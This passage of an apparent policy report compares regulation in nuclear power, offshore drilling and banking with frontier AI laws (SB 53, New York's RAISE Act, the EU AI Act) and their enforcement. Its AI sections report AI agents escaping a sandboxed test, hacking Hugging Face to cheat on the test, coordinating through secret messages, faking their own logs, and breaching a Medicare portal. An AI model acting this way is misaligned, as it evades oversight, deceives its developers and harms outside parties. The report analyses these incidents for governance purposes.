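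The central reactor rule was on a slower timetable. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the July proposal as a 553-page package of 17 measures. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, then expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, after the deadline. He said the aim was to give applicants a choice of routes to a licence. This may leave each applicant with less to do, but it can increase the total number of rules.

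The NRC is reducing inspections at the same time. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* announced a vote on 25 March 2026 that, with related changes, cuts standard inspection hours by 38%, which would reduce them from 2,012 to about 1,250. Both resident inspectors stay. Security inspections lose about half their resources, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plant owners will run the mock attacks that test their guards, while the NRC observes.

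The maxim does not support the NRC's combination of cuts, because the NRC is reducing both its rules and the hours it could spend checking compliance with those that remain. The NRC makes a different argument, that plants have become safer and many inspections find little. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), a CNN article, quotes an NRC official who said that companies "largely have taken control" of security, radiation protection and emergency planning. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, replied with the example of Fukushima in Japan, where the owner's inspections had overlooked safety problems before the 2011 disaster.

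A low number of findings is weak evidence that inspections are unnecessary, since operators may be careful because they expect inspectors. The number also depends on how hard inspectors look. King notes that minor findings reached their low in 2020 because the pandemic had disrupted inspections. Shutdowns and near-accidents are better evidence, because they happen whether or not an inspector is present. Both were much less common after 2012 than in the early 2000s, even though inspection hours were falling from their peak. That gives the NRC some reason to think it can manage with fewer hours, although the new cut is much larger than the earlier one.

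The cut is riskier because inspectors will no longer document some minor problems in their own reports, so these will appear only in the files where each plant tracks its repairs. The staff had proposed ending the separate team inspection of those files, but Crowell and two other commissioners supported a smaller team every three years instead. He argued that inspectors from outside the plant need to see what now counts as minor. The NRC may also have fewer experienced people for these inspections. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* data reports a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 full-time staff, and quotes Crowell telling Congress that the people already leaving are the most senior.

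### Piper Alpha and the safety case

British regulators of offshore oil took a different approach after a disaster in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump after colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform's work permit system should have prevented this, but the warning about the valve did not reach them. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 men.

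A government inspector visited the Piper Alpha oil platform the month before it exploded in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that such visits were too superficial to test how the company managed safety, and that they had missed obvious deficiencies. More visits of the same kind would have done little to detect such problems.

On his recommendation, the government introduced the *safety case* in 1992, a system close to enforced self-regulation. Each installation's operator must write a document identifying every hazard that could cause a major accident and showing that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The installation may not operate until the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, has accepted the document.

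The main advantage of a safety case is that the operator has to show that its operation is safe. If a regulator overlooks a hazard when writing ordinary rules, it has no rule to enforce against it. A safety case requires the operator to look for hazards first, and gives the regulator a reason to refuse permission if the operator fails to address one. This works only if the regulator employs people who can tell a sound argument from one that is merely well presented, so it spends less on writing rules but needs expensive staff.

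Without such scrutiny, a safety case can become symbolic compliance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the accident in 2009 and found the aircraft's safety case full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the document as paperwork. Britain has had no offshore accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1992, which is encouraging, but such accidents were rare before then too.

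### Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Interior Department, wrote and enforced the US rules for offshore drilling. On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The MMS had far too few inspectors. A board that the Interior Department set up after the spill found that offshore leasing had nearly tripled since 1982 while the regulatory staff had shrunk by a third. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the board reported 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 55 facilities, compared with five for 23 platforms off the West Coast. The work had also become harder, as the number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water grew from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. Inspectors told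 the board that operators constantly pressed them not to record violations and that the platforms were too hard to reach for surprise visits.

Regulators lacked expertise as well as time. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) quotes William Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill, who said regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology. The law also capped penalties at $35,000 a day for each violation, while a deepwater rig could cost around $1m a day to run. Even if inspectors had caught every violation, a company could have saved money by breaking a rule when obeying it would have stopped work for a day.

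But the most important gap was in the rules. Before leaving a well, a crew can lower the pressure inside it to see whether the cement at the bottom keeps oil and gas out. The Macondo crew did this *negative-pressure test* and misread the result. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) found that no federal rule required the test or described how to do it, and that none set detailed requirements for testing the cement. An inspector on the rig that day could have checked every rule and found no grounds to stop the work.

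So the MMS combined weak enforcement with too few rules on the steps that mattered. The rules for its own work were just as sparse. Mary Kendall, the Interior Department's acting inspector general, told Congress that only four brief subsections governed its inspection programme and five short paragraphs governed its accident investigations, as Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps* reports. Following the maxim by shortening these rules further would be unlikely to have helped.

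The MMS had also had ethics scandals, and many people blamed the spill on corruption. The commission's Chief Counsel looked for a connection but found no evidence that ethical lapses had contributed to the blowout, according to a passage quoted on Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about offshore safety. The interior secretary abolished the agency in June 2010. Its successor soon required negative-pressure tests, and from 2011 it required operators to run safety management programmes, which brought the American system closer to the British one.

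A safety case would not necessarily have prevented the blowout. Australia already used safety cases offshore when the Montara well blew out in 2009. Montara's safety case covered the rig, while a different authority approved the well's design and did little to check the company's work.

### The dog and the frisbee

The best-known argument for simple rules comes from banking, where a shortage of rules or regulators cannot explain the failure in 2008. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, traced the growth of the Basel accords, the international agreements on how much capital banks must have. The first accord, from 1988, had 30 pages, the second, from 2004, had 347, and the third, from 2010, had 616. None of the regulators foresaw the crisis, although their number had grown too. Britain had one for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and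 one for every 300 in 2011.

"The Dog and the Frisbee" takes its title from how a dog catches a frisbee. A physicist would need to calculate the effects of wind and spin, but the dog only has to keep its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant as it runs. Haldane and Madouros argue that regulators should also use rules of thumb when the world is too uncertain to model. A formula with many parameters needs a lot of data to estimate them. If the data cover only a few calm years, the formula will fit those years closely and do badly in a crisis.

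Their main target was the *risk-weighted capital ratio*. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Let *K* be a bank's capital, *A*ᵢ the value of each class of its assets and *w*ᵢ a weight for how risky that class is. The ratio is

*K* / Σ *w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ

while the simpler *leverage ratio* ignores risk:

*K* / Σ *A*ᵢ

Suppose a bank holds $50bn of government bonds with a risk weight of zero and $50bn of business loans with a risk weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are $50bn, so an 8% requirement means it needs $4bn of capital. The second Basel accord let large banks estimate many of the weights with their own models. If the bank's model puts the loans at 40%, its risk-weighted assets fall to $20bn and it needs only $1.6bn of capital. A loss of 1.6% of its total assets would wipe out that capital. Under a leverage requirement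 of 3% of total assets, the bank would need $3bn whatever weights its model produced.

Haldane and Madouros compared the two ratios across about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006, looking at which of them failed in the crisis. The leverage ratio helped to predict failure, but the risk-weighted ratio had no statistically significant relationship with it. Later work at the Bank of England, described in GlobalCapital's *When regulators admit they cannot know*, combined the leverage ratio with three other simple measures, including the loan-to-deposit ratio. These too predicted failure better than the modelled ratios.

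Some readers took this as an argument for less regulation. Rehm reports in *U.K.'s Haldane* that the Wall Street Journal concluded that no more examiners were needed. Rehm also reports that Haldane thought many people had misunderstood him. He was offering banks simpler rules and less intrusive oversight in return for structural reform. According to a Bank of England summary of the speech, he also wanted the leverage ratio to be used alongside the risk-weighted ratio, and supervisors to rely more on judgement. Judgement needs experienced staff, so his programme would have required the regulator to put less effort into applying detailed formulas and more into employing people who could work without them.

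### Is a simple ratio easier to game?

One objection is that a ratio that ignores risk rewards banks for taking more of it. If the bank in the example sold its bonds and lent the money to businesses, it would still need only $3bn of capital under the leverage requirement, compared with $8bn under the original risk weights.

The 2006 data cannot settle this, because they compare a risk-weighted measure, which banks had spent years gaming by lowering their risk weights, with the leverage ratio, which most banks had left alone. Few large banks outside North America then had to meet a leverage requirement, so the rest had little reason to manipulate that ratio.

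When investors started to watch its leverage, Lehman Brothers used a type of transaction called Repo 105 to move about $50bn off its balance sheet for a few days around the end of a quarter in 2008, the examiner in its bankruptcy found. In 2018 the Bank for International Settlements described a milder version, in which some European banks shrank their short-term lending just before each quarter's reporting date. American banks, which had to report a daily average, did this much less. That one added requirement made the simple leverage rule harder to evade.

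Later research suggests that the incentive to take risk is real but fairly small. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, a European Central Bank working paper by Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, found that European banks close to the new leverage limit took somewhat more risk, but that their extra capital more than offset it. *The more the merrier?* (2021), by Buckmann and colleagues at the Bank of England, re-examined the banks of 2005 and 2006. It found that a leverage ratio, a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding together identified most of the failures, with fewer false alarms than any one of them alone. This supports using a small set of different rules that make up for one another's weaknesses.

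The third Basel accord roughly followed this course. It added a simple rule, a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, but kept the risk weights, so the rulebook became longer.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, would have passed a simple leverage test. Its leverage ratio was about 8%, but rising interest rates had caused large losses on its bonds that did not count against its capital. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, and that supervisors had been slow to escalate. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses and had the power to act, so neither a shorter rulebook nor more inspections would have been enough.

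### Judging rules by their disasters

None of these failures cleanly tests the maxim. The operators at Three Mile Island had the training the rules required, the Macondo crew broke no rule about the pressure test because none existed, and many of the banks that collapsed in 2008 had recently reported more capital than the minimum. In each industry the regulator understood the danger poorly, and its rules had the same gaps. Fewer rules or more inspections would have helped only if they had freed someone to notice what the rules missed. Resident inspectors and safety cases are both attempts to do that.

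Investigators also identify the missing rule only after the accident. In 2009, a deepwater drilling regulator could have listed hundreds of steps that no rule covered, and would have had no reason to single out the negative-pressure test. Adding a rule for every step would have produced the kind of rulebook the Kemeny Commission criticized.

Commissions of inquiry also study failures and rarely compare them with successes. If every nuclear company in 1979 was preoccupied with regulations, that preoccupation does not explain why the accident happened at Three Mile Island rather than at another plant. It might still have raised the risk everywhere, but testing this would have required comparing plants or countries with different rules. The banking study is better in this respect because it includes survivors, though its failures all come from one crisis and so are not independent.

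The rarity of serious accidents will also make it hard to judge the NRC's cuts. Suppose that each of 95 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of ten years without one is about 91%. If the cuts doubled the risk at every reactor, that chance would still be about 83%. Ten years without a serious accident would therefore be very weak evidence that the cuts were safe.

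The NRC will have to rely on smaller events, such as shutdowns and near-accidents, and choose which ones to use before it knows how they turn out. In his vote, Crowell asked the staff to explain by the end of 2026 which indicators they would use and what results would suggest harm. Kaptur and Murray asked in September what would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed.

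## Duties of frontier AI developers and their enforcement so far

California's SB 53, the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, relies on developers to write down how they manage these risks, follow what they have written, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. It provides for no inspections, whereas an American nuclear plant has resident inspectors and gets more than a thousand hours of standard inspection a year. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a more demanding law, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026.

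### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer above the law's revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, reduces that danger, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from models that only its own staff use.

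The law doesn't define an unacceptable level of danger or adequate safeguards, so a company that promises little has little to comply with. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency reviews the company's rules and sends back weak ones. A company can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The same companies have six other main duties:

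- They must review the framework at least once a year.
- They must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising their risk assessments and the results.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
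- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.
- They must not retaliate against employees responsible for these risks who report a serious danger or a violation, and must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company.

Seven duties is a short list, though grouping them differently would change the number. An official can check compliance with some of them without inspecting the company, for example by confirming that a transparency report came out on time. But to check whether a company followed its framework, someone would need to see how it trains and tests its models.

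Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1m per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report, but the California Legislature set no penalty for those that don't.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues view the law more favourably in *Trust but Verify* (2026), as a way to produce evidence about AI risks. In their account, it relies on companies to design their own safeguards, since they have most of the expertise, and empowers public bodies to check the companies' claims.

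The text of the law supports the advocacy group's point about checking. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers submit, but creates no audit programme to find what they leave out. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which would be a step in that direction. The new staff would also have several other recent AI laws to enforce.

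### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In this report's terms, she thought it had too many principles and too few rules. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they brought the act close to SB 53.

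Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it. All frontier developers will have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file required disclosures.

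New York's law differs from California's mainly in who will enforce it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies. The office could turn the act's general duties into requirements that an inspector can check, which California's attorney general has no power to do under SB 53. But the New York office cannot penalise anyone under the act before 1 January 2027.

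Illinois went further in 2026 and passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### The European Union's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market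 by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The eight duties are broad, but a code of practice the Commission published in July 2025 makes them more specific. Its chapter on safety and security alone has ten commitments, each with several detailed measures. For example, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still show that it meets the law's duties in some other way. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes.

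Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20bn could face a fine of €600m, several hundred times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

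In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. Only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models, because the office also handles research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the act.

### Federal bills and the September accord

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in September 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, though members of Congress had proposed several. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for evaluation, with penalties of at least $1m a day for deploying one without taking part. SB 53 includes provisions for a future federal law. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent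 federal reporting standard.

In September 2026 the White House organised an accord in which major AI companies agreed to develop AI responsibly. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. A public promise can still have legal consequences, because consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading people about what they do. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on statements the company made voluntarily about its safety practices.

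| | Main duties of the largest developers | Enforcer | Staff | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | 7 | Attorney general | Number unclear; plan in 2025 to hire an AI expert and technologists | $1m per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | At least 4: framework, transparency reports, incident reports, disclosures to the state | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Number unclear | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
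| **European Union, AI Act** | 8, with more detailed commitments in the code of practice | European Commission's AI Office | More than 125 in the whole office in 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| **White House accord** | Voluntary promises | Nobody | None | None |

### The Midas Project's complaint

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring any such model to have safeguards in case it acted against its developer's wishes, and said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

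OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to a model that combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks. It compared OpenAI's framework with OpenAI's account of the model and pointed to an apparent gap. Outsiders could not tell which New York employers were breaking Local Law 144, the city's rule on automated hiring. OpenAI's reply to the complaint shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. If the wording has two reasonable readings, a company can choose the one it satisfies, and the statute contains no clearer standard.

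Outsiders still can't tell whether the attorney general agreed with the complaint. According to Mission Local, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The Hugging Face break-in

By then California was dealing with a more serious case. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with some of their usual restrictions loosened, in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. The agents found a way out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes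 After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). They were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

Around 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their own activity logs. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

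One might expect this to be just what a law on losing control of advanced AI would require a company to report. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if this results in death or bodily injury;
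- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1bn in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody died or was physically injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1bn, so the break-in plainly falls outside the first three. Whether the fourth applies is much less clear. Agents that fake their logs are deceiving their developer. This happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking and did not say it was also testing whether the agents would deceive its monitors, so the exemption for evaluations arguably would not apply. The state would still have to show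 that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, which is a matter of judgement. Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the wording of the law also allows the opposite one.

The case resembles the Deepwater Horizon blowout, where no federal rule covered the pressure test that the crew misread. California had a rule about dangerous incidents, but its legislators had set the threshold with deaths and enormous losses in mind. More staff at the Office of Emergency Services would not have lowered that threshold. New York's law will have the same gap, because its definition has the same injury requirement and exemption for evaluations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The new office in New York can write rules to implement the act, but it probably can't widen the legislature's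 definition.

OpenAI has asked California to close part of the gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That requirement closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but might not cover a serious incident of another kind.

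State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the governor's 2024 veto of his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. A yearly audit might have found the flaws in OpenAI's test environment, but it might also have missed them, as inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant missed a cavity in a reactor lid.

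### California's suit under older laws

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and later that month served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which compels a company to hand over information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) takes these dates from his office, while IBTimes UK puts the subpoena in October. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. It also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

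According to news accounts, the complaint makes two legal claims, neither under SB 53. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of a whole community. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. It could also add claims later if it obtains evidence that OpenAI did not follow its own framework.

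Bonta had several good reasons to prefer the older laws. His fellow officials had already said that the break-in did not have to be reported. SB 53 also has no general requirement to test models carefully. It requires a company to do what its framework promises, and the Midas Project's complaint had shown how much room for argument that leaves. The law's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, while a claim of deceptive business practice has neither limit.

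The remedies probably mattered as well. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a civil penalty for a breach of its main duties. Under the older laws he can ask a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and he has done so. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given where and how OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous.

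The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, so a larger fine per violation can't have been the reason. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two named OpenAI companies would owe at most $400,000 between them. But courts can instead count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302m penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, counting more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. OpenAI has so many users that the total could be large if a court found that the company had deceived them about safety.

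The choice of laws suggests that SB 53 was too narrow for the first big case it might have covered. It also shows the advantage of having a broad principle as a backup. The Unfair Competition Law predates AI agents, yet it can cover conduct that SB 53 missed. The disadvantage is that OpenAI could not have looked up in advance how much monitoring would make its testing "fair", and a judge will now have to decide that after the harm, perhaps years later.

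OpenAI rejects the allegations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that all the major AI labs had found, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. He has a point about the other companies, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and Anthropic is based in San Francisco too. A broad law gives an attorney general wide discretion over whom to sue. Still, a prosecutor with limited staff has to choose which case to bring first, and an attack by 700 agents on another company is a reasonable choice.

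The two sides also dispute how much OpenAI has told the state. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). If the state is right, it needed subpoenas and then a lawsuit to learn what a nuclear inspector could find out by asking to see the logs. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side must give the other its evidence. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

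### Florida and the other states

Florida had sued OpenAI more than five months earlier. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, concerns harm to ChatGPT users and names as defendants five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. The state wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and an injunction requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

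At least eight states had sued over harm from the chatbot by November. Because none of them needed a frontier AI law to sue, the cases provide little evidence of how states enforce duties on catastrophic risk. They do show that attorneys general are willing to take a large AI developer to court under the general laws they already know how to use.

The break-in has led to slower inquiries elsewhere. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI and told it to preserve its records. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* accuses the company of running an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation of the whole industry.

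### The Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission is further from imposing a penalty than California, but it is acting under a law written for these models. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about several incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. A test contractor had mistakenly left a connection to the real internet open, and the model exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November.

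On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act therefore does not cover accidents during testing. A Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules while a model was being tested, but would apply them if the model got out of the test environment and affected the European market.

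The text gives the Commission some support. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test that escaped onto the internet, even unintentionally. The provision requiring developers to assess systemic risks also refers to risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the July test had not been released to the public, which implies that the other had. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic could still reply that a test meant to be sealed is development work of the kind the legislature chose to exempt, and the EU's courts may have to settle the question.

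### Few rules, many rules and who enforces them

SB 53 has few rules, and officials enforce them unreliably. No official has the job of visiting developers to check whether they follow their frameworks, and the public learned of the largest known incident from the company responsible. The absence of a known penalty is, on its own, weak evidence of poor enforcement, since companies might be complying. Eleven months is also a short time to judge a new law. Bonta's suit shows that California is willing to act against a developer, which may make companies take SB 53 more seriously.

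The RAISE Act will also have few rules, at least until the new office writes more, and it can't yet be classed as enforced or unenforced. The White House accord has few promises and no enforcement, so it belongs in the same category as SB 53, though a company that broke the accord would not be breaking the law.

The EU has the most requirements, but its enforcement is still unproven. The Commission spent its first four months with full powers collecting information, which is a normal way to begin a formal case. The EU provisionally belongs in the category of many rules and unreliable enforcement, but it has the best chance of leaving that category because the Commission can evaluate a model without waiting for an accident and can impose a fine large enough to matter to any developer. If the Commission opens proceedings and loses on the research exemption, the EU's rules for general-purpose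 models will still apply to every model on the European market, but developers will know that the Commission cannot act on an accident during testing.

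## How violations inside an AI developer are detected

A regulator of frontier AI has few firms to watch. If five large developers each owe the seven duties in SB 53, a small office could check all 35 combinations of developer and duty every month. But the training runs, tests and messages that would expose a violation are on the companies' own computers. An outside official mostly sees what a company has chosen to publish, so monthly checks won't reveal what the company leaves out.

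A large fine doesn't make up for a low chance of detection. If the European Commission found one violation in a hundred, the expected penalty from a €600m fine would be only €6m, which a large developer might willingly pay to release a model a week sooner. If it found half of them, the same fine would give an expected penalty of €300m.

### What developers report about themselves

A developer's own report can reveal more than any other source because the company has the logs. But the company decides what to look for and, within the law, what to disclose.

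Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. California's attorney general counts about 80 losses of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two counts may use different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, but nobody outside the company can reconcile them.

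Governments have also learned of incidents late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

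A delay like this can include both the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it takes to tell anyone. California's 15-day deadline limits only the time after discovery. A developer that monitors its agents badly can therefore report very late without missing the deadline. The Medicare breach probably fell below California's threshold, since there is no sign that it injured anybody.

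*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes further gaps that Gomez and colleagues found by comparing SB 53 with the EU's AI Act. Developers have no duty to report near misses, and there is no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. In principle, a company could lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to file an incident report with the state.

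Companies also take a risk by being open. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own count of its losses of control, and a competitor that had kept no count would have given the state less evidence. As with New York's hiring audits, the threat of a lawsuit can discourage the disclosure that outsiders need.

### Employees

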